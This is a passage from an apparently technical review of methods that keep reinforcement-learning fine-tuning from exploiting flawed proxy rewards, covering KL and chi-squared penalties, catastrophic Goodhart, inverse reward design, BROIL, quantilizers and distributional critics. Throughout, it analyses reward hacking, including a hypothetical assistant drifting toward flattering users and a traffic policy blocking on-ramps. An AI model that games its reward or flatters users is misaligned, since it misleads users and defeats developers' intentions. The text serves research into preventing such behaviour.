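In principle, changing the reward can make the penalised objective produce the robust policy. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of rewards there is a single reward whose entropy-regularised optimum is the robust policy for the whole set. The construction sets that reward to the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, so someone has to solve the robust problem for a set of rewards that includes H2 before the penalty can reproduce the answer.

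### Heavy-tailed errors

In the example, a small enough policy change kept the learned reward from rising much. This can fail when the learned reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, meaning that the chance of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high mean learned reward with a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

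Their construction moves a little probability onto extreme scores. To raise the mean by about 10, the policy can produce responses that score above t with probability 10/t. The KL divergence this takes depends on how rare such responses were to begin with:

| t | Probability of a score above t after the change | KL divergence if it was 1/t³ before | KL divergence if it was exp(−t) before |
|---|---|---|---|
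| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL penalty becomes negligible relative to the gain in reward as t grows. With the exponential tail and β = 1, the penalty always roughly equals the gain. The log-mean-exponential formula also shows that the penalised objective has no upper limit when the reward is heavy-tailed, because the mean of exp(r/β) is then infinite for every β.

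The last policy in the heavy-tailed column writes ordinary responses 99.999% of the time, so if the extreme scores are errors, its true reward has hardly changed even though its learned reward has risen sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that training achieves nothing, which is milder than the harm done by flattery in the example. They add that other kinds of policy also score well, and that which kind emerges depends on the training process.

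They also proved that if the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the mean true reward grows without bound as β approaches zero. This can fail without independence. In one of their counterexamples, the error averages zero at every level of true reward, but it is large for mediocre responses and absent for very good or very bad ones. Selecting for an extremely high proxy score then mostly finds mediocre responses whose errors happened to raise their scores.

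Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, are heavy-tailed. They had both models score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and had the larger one also score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores on the Llama text looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores on random text, but the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in mean score, but its KL divergence from Llama would be 13.35, because Llama would almost never write that sequence. No search can cover all possible sequences, so this is evidence for light tails, not proof.

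Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiment because the proxy's errors were not independent of the true reward. Something that makes the proxy overrate a response, such as flattery, may also make the response worse. In the three-option example, all the rewards are bounded, so no tail is heavy, yet the KL penalty still lets the policy drift towards the one bad option. Capping the reward, which Kwa and colleagues mention as a way to rule out catastrophic Goodhart, would not help there, and it can do damage when extreme values are real, as with a trading agent's profits.

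### Penalising large probability ratios

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL divergence is the wrong measure for this purpose, even with bounded rewards. They propose the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of the ratio π/π_ref under the policy, up to a constant and a scale factor. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so it increases only slightly when a rare response becomes thousands of times as likely.

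The reason for preferring the plain ratio is statistical. A reward model fitted to responses from the reference policy should have a small average squared error on such responses. For another policy, the average error is at most

√(mean of π/π_ref under the policy × mean squared error under the reference policy)

So the chi-squared divergence measures how far the reward model's accuracy carries over to the new policy. In that sense it works as a form of pessimism, marking down policies that rely on responses the data hardly cover. (A related inequality, for proxies that correlate with the true reward, comes up in the next section.)

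The paper's method, χPO, adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. It is a one-line change to direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL penalty alone lets a response's probability grow by a factor of up to about exp(R/β), while the combined penalty limits the factor to about 1 + R/β.

Suppose the reference policy produces a response once in 10,000 times, and the reward model scores it 8 points above everything else. With β = 1, the KL-penalised policy produces it 23% of the time. Under the combined penalty, the policy produces it about 0.07% of the time.

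The advantage is smaller when the bad response is already fairly common. With the combined penalty and β = 1, the assistant with three options flatters 12.6% of the time, compared with 39% under the KL penalty. Much of this difference arises because the combined penalty is stronger at the same β. With a KL penalty at β = 2.4, the assistant has the same mean under H1 as with the combined penalty, 5.81, and flatters 13.4% of the time. The means under H2 are then 3.54 for the combined penalty and 3.40 for the KL penalty.

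Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, the shortfall of χPO's policy against any rival policy is at most a constant times

√((mean of π/π_ref under the rival) / n)

where n is the number of comparisons. The learned policy therefore competes with every policy that the data cover well. Direct preference optimisation has no such guarantee. Its data requirements depend on the worst-covered policy it could have chosen, and Huang and colleagues give an example in which no β makes it perform comparably.

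The theorem assumes that the policy class contains the optimum of the penalised problem and that the rewards implied by its policies are bounded. The constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best β depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know.

It also assumes that the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. That assumption allows for noisy raters and limited data, but not for a consistent bias in the raters' preferences, such as the liking for flattery that Shapira and colleagues analyze.

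## Where does the set of plausible rewards come from?

Neither a risk measure nor a KL penalty can turn H1 into H2, so somebody has to put H2 into the set. Developers rarely have a rival hypothesis as explicit as H2. They usually have a proxy reward, a policy whose behaviour they know fairly well, and some idea of how far to trust the proxy. They can build a set of rewards from these in several ways, and a max-min guarantee depends on which one they use.

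### Treating the proxy as evidence

One approach is to infer the designer's intentions from the proxy reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, and tests it on maps of dirt and grass. After deployment, the robot comes across lava. The proxy gives lava an arbitrary value, because the test maps had no lava and so its value could not have affected the tests.

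Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that work well in the environment they have in mind:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(k · mean true return of a policy trained on the proxy)

The return is measured in the training environment, and k reflects the designer's skill. Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with a prior over true rewards to give a posterior, the updated belief. The training maps contain grass but no lava, so the proxy gives evidence about how bad grass is, while the belief about lava stays as wide as the prior.

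The robot then draws a sample of reward functions from the posterior and picks the route whose lowest reward across the sample is highest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on maps that were 5% lava. When the robot could identify terrain types directly, it reliably avoided the lava, whereas a robot that simply optimized the proxy often drove through it. The method also worked when the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings per square. It did much worse when the designer had defined the proxy on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

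Taking the worst reward separately at each step worked better than taking one worst reward for the whole route. The separate minimums correspond to the rectangular set, which is normally too cautious, but here the caution made up for having few samples. With a separate minimum at each step, a terrain type counts as bad if any one sample gives it a low reward, while a single minimum for the route needs one sample that gives every dangerous terrain a low reward at once.

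The method has a cost, because the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold".

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to designers who write a separate proxy reward for each environment. It treats the proxies as independent evidence about one true reward. But the robot maximises the expected reward under the posterior, which is the same as using a single averaged reward, so the remaining uncertainty doesn't affect its choices.

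### Making a risk measure respond to reward uncertainty

Suppose the developers give H2 a probability of 0.1. Flattery's mean over the two hypotheses is then 6.2, which is still higher than the tool call's 6.

A risk measure can account for the disagreement between H1 and H2 if the developers pick one at random to score each run, as described earlier. The unknown reward then acts as a part of the state that the policy never observes, and uncertainty about the reward becomes randomness in the outcomes of a larger decision process.

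The result depends on whether the developers average over runs before applying the risk measure:

| Option | Mean over both hypotheses | CVaR at 0.4 over hypotheses | CVaR at 0.4 over runs and hypotheses together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tool call | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Flattering answer | 6.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The scores in the middle column start from each option's mean return under each hypothesis. Flattery scores 3.5, as in the previous section, but the tool call scores highest because its mean is 6 under both hypotheses. In the last column, the tool's failures count as bad outcomes too, and the plain answer scores highest.

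Developers can also control the two kinds of caution separately. *Risk-Averse Decision-Making under Parametric Uncertainty* (Eriksson, 2022) describes a composite risk measure that applies one risk measure to the runs within each hypothesis and another to the results across hypotheses. If both measures are coherent, so is the composite. With CVaR at level 0.9 over runs and 0.4 over hypotheses, the tool call scores 5.56 and still beats the plain answer.

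### BROIL

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, apply CVaR to a belief over reward functions. Their method, BROIL, maximises

w · (mean over the belief) + (1 − w) · (CVaR over the belief)

where each reward function contributes the policy's mean return under it. With H2 at probability 0.1 and a CVaR level of 0.4, BROIL flatters only if w is above about 0.93.

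Suppose the belief consists of N sampled reward functions. The mean return under sample i is vᵢ = Σ μ(s, a) rᵢ(s, a), where μ is the occupancy measure. The general formula for CVaR, a maximum over z, applies to these values as it did to the returns of single runs. Each vᵢ is linear in μ, so the whole problem is a linear program and does not need a rectangular set. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

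"Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning" tested its method, BROIL, on a machine that ages through four states. Repairs have a roughly known cost, while neglect is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. The paper drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and computed the CVaR over the worst 1%. The policy with the best mean never repaired the machine. The policy with the best CVaR always repaired it in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before that.

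BROIL can also subtract a demonstrator's return under the same reward function before it computes the CVaR. Like regret, this cancels any constant added to every value under a hypothesis. Without this subtraction, if the developers add 20 to every value in H2, flattery's CVaR rises from 3.5 to 8, which makes it the highest. If they subtract the return of the reference policy from the previous section (60% plain answers, 35% tool calls and 5% flattery), the tool call scores 0.5 and flattery −1.8, with or without the extra 20.

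The choice of baseline can change the policy considerably. In another test, a demonstration followed a route over white squares and avoided red ones, which left the penalty for red unclear. Without a baseline, BROIL took a shortcut through a red square because white squares might also carry a penalty and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. With the demonstrator as the baseline, it avoided red squares. BROIL beat a max-min method and a risk-neutral one on both mean and CVaR, but the comparison scored policies under the sampled beliefs, so it shows that BROIL optimises its objective well without testing whether those beliefs were accurate.

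Linear programming needs known transition probabilities and a manageable number of states. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements. For the CVaR part of the objective, each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy to collect a batch of runs.
2. Score every run under every reward hypothesis, and average the scores to estimate each vᵢ.
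3. Find the best z by trying each vᵢ in the CVaR formula.
4. Take an ordinary policy-gradient step on the hypotheses with vᵢ at or below z, weighted by their probabilities.

The CVaR policy gradient for outcome randomness discards most of its runs. This method ignores the reward hypotheses under which the policy does well but uses every run to evaluate the rest, so it needs no more runs than ordinary training. It needs N scores for each run, one per hypothesis, which takes a lot of compute if every hypothesis is a large reward model. Javed and colleagues report that it outperformed leading imitation methods when the demonstrations were ambiguous.

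### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

A belief over rewards needs a prior, which is hard to write down when the reward depends on something as complicated as the quality of an answer. A weaker assumption is that the proxy tracks the true reward reasonably well on familiar behaviour.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a correlated proxy as one that has a positive correlation, ρ, with the true reward. The correlation is taken over state-action pairs sampled from the reference policy's occupancy measure, scaled to add up to 1. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

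In their traffic simulation, for example, a few autonomous cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward penalises commuting time, and the proxy rewards average speed. The two rewards correlate well when the autonomous cars drive as people do. But a policy trained on the proxy learns to block the on-ramps, so that motorway traffic moves freely while everyone on the ramps waits.

Under this definition, the proxy's error at any one pair can be any size, as long as the reference policy rarely visits that pair. A set that limits the error at every pair to some fixed amount would exclude the blocked ramp, where the error is very large.

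Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take every reward function with a given correlation ρ as the uncertainty set and solve the max-min problem. Let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the proxy under the reference policy. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between their occupancy measures, which is the average of μ/μ_ref under the new policy, minus 1. If the true reward is in the set, then

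true gain ≥ ρg − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²)

where the true gain is in standard deviations of the true reward.

If both rewards are measured in standard deviations from their means under the reference policy, the true reward is ρ times the proxy plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The proxy part contributes ρg to the true gain. The adversary controls the remainder and does the most damage by lowering the reward wherever the policy's visits have increased by more than the proxy accounts for. The quantity χ² − g² measures how much of the policy's change the proxy doesn't account for.

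Suppose the correlation ρ is 0.8 and training has raised the proxy by g = 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 1.5, the guaranteed true gain is 0.8 − 0.6 · √0.5 = 0.38. If χ² is 4 for the same proxy gain, the guarantee is 0.8 − 0.6 · √3 = −0.24, so the policy may be worse than the reference. The guarantee is zero when χ² = g²/(1 − ρ²), which is 2.78 here.

Laidlaw and colleagues had already proved a looser bound,

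true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (g − √((1 − ρ²)χ²))

which gives 0.33 and −0.25 in the same two cases. It crosses zero at the same χ², so both bounds certify the same policies as improvements.

The bounds use occupancy measures because limiting the change in each action isn't enough when a run has many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly too little insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. The two approaches are equivalent for a language model that writes a single answer.

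### What the experiments found

Laidlaw and colleagues tested a chi-squared penalty based on their bound. They estimated the ratio μ/μ_ref with a discriminator, a network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Besides traffic and insulin, they tested the penalty on lockdown policy in a simulated pandemic, a grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and a language model whose "true" reward came from a larger reward model than the one used as the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs; higher is better.

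| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancies | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the reference. Penalising occupancies had the clearest advantage in the glucose and tomato tasks. For the language model, the last two rows differ only in the choice of divergence, and the gap of 0.13 between them is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs (0.27). The strength of each penalty was also tuned on the true reward, which real developers could not do.

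Liu and colleagues used the same five environments. Their language model had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward model had 70 million, and the reward model used as the true reward had 8 billion. They compared max-min training with the chi-squared method on the true reward and on the worst-case gain over the reference policy. Their reference scores differ from those above, so only comparisons within a table are meaningful.

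| Measure | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, reference | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79,700 | 5.96 | 15.97 |
| True reward, chi-squared penalty | −666 | −12.84 | −49,700 | 9.10 | 16.51 |
| True reward, max-min | −750 | −11.01 | −48,200 | 8.24 | 16.32 |
| Worst-case gain, chi-squared penalty | −19,600 | −5.3 million | −27.5 | −1.51 | −1.84 |
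| Worst-case gain, max-min | −268 | −63 | −1.7 | −1.37 | −0.10 |

Max-min training had the better worst case everywhere, which is what it optimises. On the true reward, it did better in two environments and worse in three, including the language model. There it still beat the average of five small reward models, which scored 16.12. (Ensembles of that kind come up again when we turn to worst-case rewards for language models.)

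Every worst-case gain in the table is negative, whereas the reference policy has a worst-case gain of exactly 0. By the max-min criterion, then, keeping the reference policy would have been better than training. The optimal max-min policy can't score below 0, so training must not have reached it. The true reward rose in all five environments, but the bound didn't guarantee any of those improvements.

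The results also depended heavily on the assumed correlation. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best worst-case return. In traffic, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a policy with a higher true reward than the reference policy. The other seven led to reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it.

A narrower set helped when its assumptions were right. A second version limited the set to weighted sums of known features, such as speed and distance between cars. The worst-case gain was then 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. When the set instead used the features of the true reward, some of which were missing from training, the worst-case gains fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

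### A limit on expected cost

Another way to build a set is to limit how much harm the proxy can miss under ordinary behaviour. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announced Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Ordinary trading hardly ever causes one, but the most profitable strategy might.

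A quantilizer ranks actions by the proxy and samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the reference policy. With q = 0.1, it picks at random from the best tenth of what the reference policy would do. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. So if the true reward is the proxy minus some hidden cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost of the base distribution

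If ordinary behaviour has an average hidden cost of 0.01, the quantilizer's is at most 0.1, even if nobody knows which actions are costly.

This is also the solution to a max-min problem. Suppose the set contains every hidden cost whose average under the base distribution is at most c. The adversary puts all of the cost on the action whose probability has grown by the largest factor, so the worst case is

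mean proxy reward − c · (largest value of π/π_ref)

Among policies that keep that ratio within a given limit, the quantilizer has the highest mean proxy reward. It can multiply the probabilities of high-scoring actions by up to 1/q, much as the adversary in CVaR can multiply the probabilities of bad runs by up to 1/α.

How well quantilizing works depends on how rare the bad action is in the reference policy. With the 60/35/5 reference policy and q = 0.4, the quantilizer calls the tool 87.5% of the time and flatters the other 12.5%. Its mean under H2 is 4.0, below the reference policy's 4.6. If the reference policy instead flattered only once in 1,000 answers, with the same ratio of plain answers to tool calls, a quantilizer with q = 0.369 would call the tool 99.7% of the time. Its mean under H2 would be 5.96.

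For multi-step tasks, the quantilizer should rank whole runs. If it picks from the top tenth separately at each of ten steps, a run can become up to ten billion times as likely, which makes the bound useless.

### Where the reference policy never goes

The correlation set and the cost set both describe rewards through averages under the reference policy. If that policy never visits a state-action pair, the averages don't constrain the reward there, and the adversary can make it arbitrarily low. Any policy that does visit the pair has infinite chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. A robust policy can therefore change how often it visits the pairs that the reference policy visits, but it can't visit any others.

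Inverse reward design is less strict because its prior still applies in unfamiliar places. If the prior limits the penalty for lava to 10 points, the robot may cross a little lava for a large enough reward, so the guarantee depends entirely on the prior.

Language models normally give every response some probability, so the divergence is finite, but it can be very large. If the reference policy produces a response once in a million samples and the new policy produces it 1% of the time, that response alone adds about 100 to χ². With a correlation of 0.8, the bound would then guarantee an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeded 6 standard deviations.

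For a language model that writes single answers, developers can calculate the ratio π/π_ref from token probabilities. In other environments they must estimate it, and the estimate is least reliable for rare events. Liu and colleagues found that the original chi-squared method didn't train its discriminator enough, so its traffic policy still visited pairs that the reference policy never did. They left these pairs out of their worst-case figures and reported how often the pairs occurred. With a better-trained discriminator, they found no such pairs in the pandemic and glucose tests, but they acknowledge that the discriminator may have missed them.

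### Can anyone check the set?

Laidlaw and colleagues write that developers can test empirically whether the paper's lower bound is above zero. Developers can measure the proxy gain and estimate the divergence, but the bound also depends on the proxy's correlation with the true reward, which nobody has written down.

Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the correlation from a sample of the reference policy's behaviour labelled with the true reward. With 100 labelled examples and a measured correlation of 0.8, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. Using the lower end reduces the guaranteed gain in the earlier example from 0.38 to 0.22.

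That interval assumes roughly normal data, and rare failures break the assumption. If the reference policy flatters once in 1,000 answers, the correlation between H1 and H2 is about 0.57. A max-min policy computed from this value and H2's mean and spread calls the tool 99% of the time. But a sample of 300 answers has a 74% chance of containing no flattery. H1 and H2 agree on everything else, so the correlation measured in such a sample would be exactly 1, the penalty would disappear, and the policy would always flatter.

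The problem is easier to spot if the reference policy flatters 5% of the time. The correlation between H1 and H2 is then −0.68, so H1 doesn't count as a correlated proxy for H2, and a few hundred accurate labels would almost certainly be enough to show that.

If the raters who supply the labels share the liking for flattery that Shapira and colleagues describe, the proxy will correlate well with the labels but badly with what the designers want. Checking the proxy against a larger reward model has the same weakness if both models learned from similar raters. The guaranteed gain is measured in standard deviations of the true reward, so a developer who doesn't know that scale can't tell whether a possible loss of 0.24 is trivial or serious.

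Beliefs over rewards have a similar problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the reward had to be a weighted sum of the terrain's colour values, for example, probably no choice of weights would capture what the designer wanted. Their model of the designer also doesn't allow for systematic mistakes. Held-out human judgements can show that a set is too small, if they contradict every reward in it, but agreement on familiar cases doesn't show that the set is large enough for unfamiliar ones.

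Liu and colleagues propose minimising the largest regret over a range of correlations, so that developers don't have to choose a single value, but they haven't tested this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to use their uncertainty to ask the designer further questions. A robot could also learn from the answers that the pot of gold is safe to approach.

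## How has distributional learning been used to fine-tune language models?

Researchers have trained two kinds of distribution for language models under the same name. The first is the distribution of rewards that a partly written response would earn if a model finished it many times. The second is the distribution of scores that different people would give to one finished response. Neither measures doubt about the reward, even when it is wide, so somebody still has to supply the rival rewards that the robust methods described so far need.

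### Steering a model by how its answers end

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, left the language model's weights unchanged and trained a second, smaller model to steer its choice of tokens. The smaller model learns the distribution of the final reward z when the reference policy finishes a partly written response. The steered policy then picks each next token with probability proportional to

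π_ref(token | text so far) · mean of exp(z/β)

where the mean is over the reference policy's completions after that token. If the learned distribution is correct, this is exactly the best KL-penalised policy. It follows from applying the log-mean-exponential identity token by token.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Choose a random position in the response and let the current steered policy write up to it.
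2. Let the reference policy finish the response, then score it.
3. Label every prefix from that position onwards with the score.
4. Fit the reward distribution to all the labels collected so far by maximum likelihood. For pass-or-fail rewards this means learning one probability, and for other rewards the model can learn the probabilities of a set of bins, as C51 does.

The first step matters because a steered policy soon generates prefixes that the reference policy rarely would, and the predictions must also be accurate on those prefixes.

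Q♯ labels each prefix with a reward that a finished response earned, whereas C51 bootstraps, meaning that it builds its estimates on other estimates. Q♯'s target is the distribution of rewards under the reference policy, which stays fixed while the steered policy improves. This distribution doesn't depend on β, so developers can change the strength of the KL penalty after training.

An example from the paper shows why the mean reward isn't enough to choose a token. If the first token is A, the reward is always 0.1. If it is B, 5% of the reference policy's completions earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, for a mean of 0.05. Controlled decoding, an earlier method that steers by the mean, favors A. But the steered policy also chooses the later tokens, so after B it can make the reward of 1 far more likely than 5%. With β = 0.1, the mean of exp(z/β), where z is the reward, is 2.7 for A and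 about 1,100 for B.

This reasoning fails if the later outcomes depend on luck. Suppose an assistant can call a tool that works 20% of the time and is worth 10 when it does. The mean is 2, but with β = 1 the formula gives the call a value of 8.4, well above a plain answer worth 5, although no choice of later tokens makes the tool more reliable. Zhou and colleagues assume deterministic transitions, so the formula doesn't suit agents that depend on databases or customers.

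### Results on graphs and mathematics

Zhou and colleagues first tested Q♯ on a path-finding puzzle. A star graph has d paths leading out from a central node, and the model has to write the path to a given goal. Ordinary pretraining teaches the model a shortcut, picking a first node at random and following that path to its end, so it is right only 1/d of the time. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and a variant of direct preference optimisation did no better, and direct preference optimisation itself scored zero. They report near-perfect accuracy for Q♯, but controlled decoding, which learns only a mean, did about as well. The success therefore seems to come from steering with a separate value model, not from learning a distribution.

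They also used a 1-billion-parameter model to steer 8-billion-parameter Llama models on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The table gives accuracy on a single attempt and the KL divergence from the reference policy.

| Benchmark and model | Reference accuracy | Controlled decoding: accuracy | Q♯: accuracy | Controlled decoding: KL | Q♯: KL |
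|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ was only slightly more accurate than controlled decoding, but it moved less than half as far from the reference policy. The same small model also raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%.

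Replacing the distributional loss with squared error lowered validation accuracy from 82.3% to 81.4% on GSM8K and from 67.4% to 65.4% on MATH. With pass-or-fail rewards, the mean determines the whole distribution, so the distributional loss probably did better because it is better behaved, which also explains the gain for C51.

These experiments scored answers by correctness. In a chat application, z would be the score from a learned reward model, and under H1 every flattering continuation would score 8.

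### A bound that depends on variance

Zhou and colleagues also prove that Q♯ learns faster when the reference policy's rewards vary little. In general, the steered policy's total shortfall from the best KL-penalised policy over K rounds grows at most in proportion to √K. If all the reference policy's completions from each prefix earn the same reward, it grows only like log K.

For pass-or-fail rewards, the relevant measure of variation is (1 − p)/p, where p is the reference policy's chance of success from a given prefix. This measure is 1 when p is 0.5 and 99 when p is 0.01, so the bound is much weaker on problems the reference policy rarely solves.

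The proof assumes deterministic transitions and a model class that contains the reference policy's true reward distribution. Earlier distributional bounds required a stronger condition on the class, which Q♯ doesn't need because it makes no backups. The theorem covers a version of the algorithm that tries a random token at the switching point, and the bound is proportional to the number of possible tokens. Llama 3 has more than 100,000 possible tokens, so the theorem is more useful for understanding how learning speed depends on variance than for estimating how much data a developer will need.

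### Distributional critics when the reward is reliable

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for fine-tuning language models, updates the model's weights using the advantage, which is the actual reward minus the critic's prediction. Several recent papers replace the usual critic with one that outputs a distribution.

*Start Classifying* attributes part of its HL-Gauss critic's accuracy gain on mathematics problems to better-calibrated predictions. On one competition benchmark, the squared-error critic overrated answers that were likely to fail. The average advantage was −0.60 for wrong answers and only +0.23 for right ones, so training penalised failure much more than it rewarded success. With the HL-Gauss critic, the averages were about equal in size, at 0.46.

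The researchers checked the predictions by sampling 256 completions of each prefix and counting the successes. The HL-Gauss critic's Brier score, a squared error for predicted probabilities, was 19% lower. Sampling new completions is the right way to test predicted returns, but it can't show whether the reward is correct. The policy still received only the mean of the critic's distribution.

The improvement may not be reliable. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) tested the HL-Gauss critic on coding, mathematics and search tasks, with one run per task. Training with it collapsed on at least one task, as it did with every other baseline. In the coding run, the critic's predictions became accurate only after the policy had collapsed.

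*EasyPPO* uses the spread of returns without training a model to predict it. A squared-error critic's updates reflect both its prediction error and the randomness of the sampled return. As the predictions improve, the randomness dominates, and prompts with highly variable returns have too much influence. EasyPPO samples 16 or 32 responses to each prompt and divides the prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of their returns. Combined with two other changes to critic training, this kept training stable on all three tasks and beat PPO's best scores by 1.5 to 3.7 points out of 100. When the coding task was repeated with three runs per method, the strongest baseline collapsed in two runs and EasyPPO in none.

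### Distributional critics when the reward is noisy

In *DVPO*, Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025) tested a distributional critic with rewards that were often wrong. For mathematics and science, they took five answers to each question from the original model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, and treated the most common one as correct. For dialogue, they used a learned reward model.

DVPO's critic has three output heads, each predicting 200 quantiles of the return, and averages their predictions. Extra terms in the loss narrow the lower tail, which the researchers associate with noise, and widen the upper tail to preserve exploration. The policy again receives only the mean. *DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, replaces the separate quantiles with a learned flow that gradually turns random numbers into samples of the return.

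The table gives average accuracy over the same seven mathematics and science benchmarks. The worst-case critic always uses the lowest of its value estimates.

| Method | Trained on science questions | Trained on mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| PPO | 37.3% | 34.7% |
| PPO with worst-case critic | 36.2% | 36.0% |
| DVPO | 39.6% | 39.7% |
| DFPO | 40.3% | 39.3% |

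Learning a distribution was not enough to produce these gains. Without its tail control, DVPO's accuracy after science training fell to 36.4%, below ordinary PPO. In *DFPO*, the distributional loss alone reached 36.6%. Halving or doubling the chosen size of the tails that DVPO adjusts also lowered accuracy by more than two points. Accuracy on the three science benchmarks stayed below 6% for every method, so nearly all of the improvement came from mathematics.

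In dialogue, distributional learning helped mainly by preventing a collapse in performance. The original model scored 86.3%, DVPO 86.8% and DFPO 87.3%. GRPO, a popular method that compares responses to the same prompt instead of using a critic, fell below 30% in both papers.

The noise in these experiments includes consistent errors, which a return distribution can't reveal. Suppose the original model answers a question with 12 in 70% of its attempts and with the correct 15 in the rest. A majority vote over five attempts picks 12 about 84% of the time. If 12 wins, every later answer of 12 earns a reward of 1 and every answer of 15 earns 0. As training makes 12 more common, the critic's distribution narrows towards 1, so it looks more certain even as the policy gets worse. *DVPO* acknowledges that severely corrupted or misspecified rewards can still harm training.

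### When raters disagree

A distributional reward model outputs a distribution of scores for a finished response, instead of the single score an ordinary reward model gives, because people may value the same response differently.

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's values. They proved that when hidden context is present, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each option beats the others.

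Suppose raters compare flattery with the plain answer, and 60% of them value answers according to H1 and 40% according to H2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group prefers flattery 95% of the time and the second almost never does, so flattery wins 57% of all comparisons. A reward model fitted to these choices scores flattery 0.29 points above the plain answer, even though flattery's average value across raters is 0.8 and the plain answer's is 5. The comparisons reflect how many raters prefer flattery but contain little information about how strongly the others object.

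Their alternative gives each response a distribution of scores. It learns the distribution from preference data alone, by maximising the likelihood that the preferred response ranks higher, as Dorka (2024) explains in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*.

Comparing flattery only with the plain answer can't show that there are two groups, because flattery would also win 57% of the time if everyone were nearly indifferent. Adding a third response that everybody values at 0 would help, and flattery would beat it 60% of the time. If there were only one group, that would mean flattery's value was about 0.4, and flattery would beat the plain answer in only 1% of comparisons. Since it wins 57% of them, there must be more than one group.

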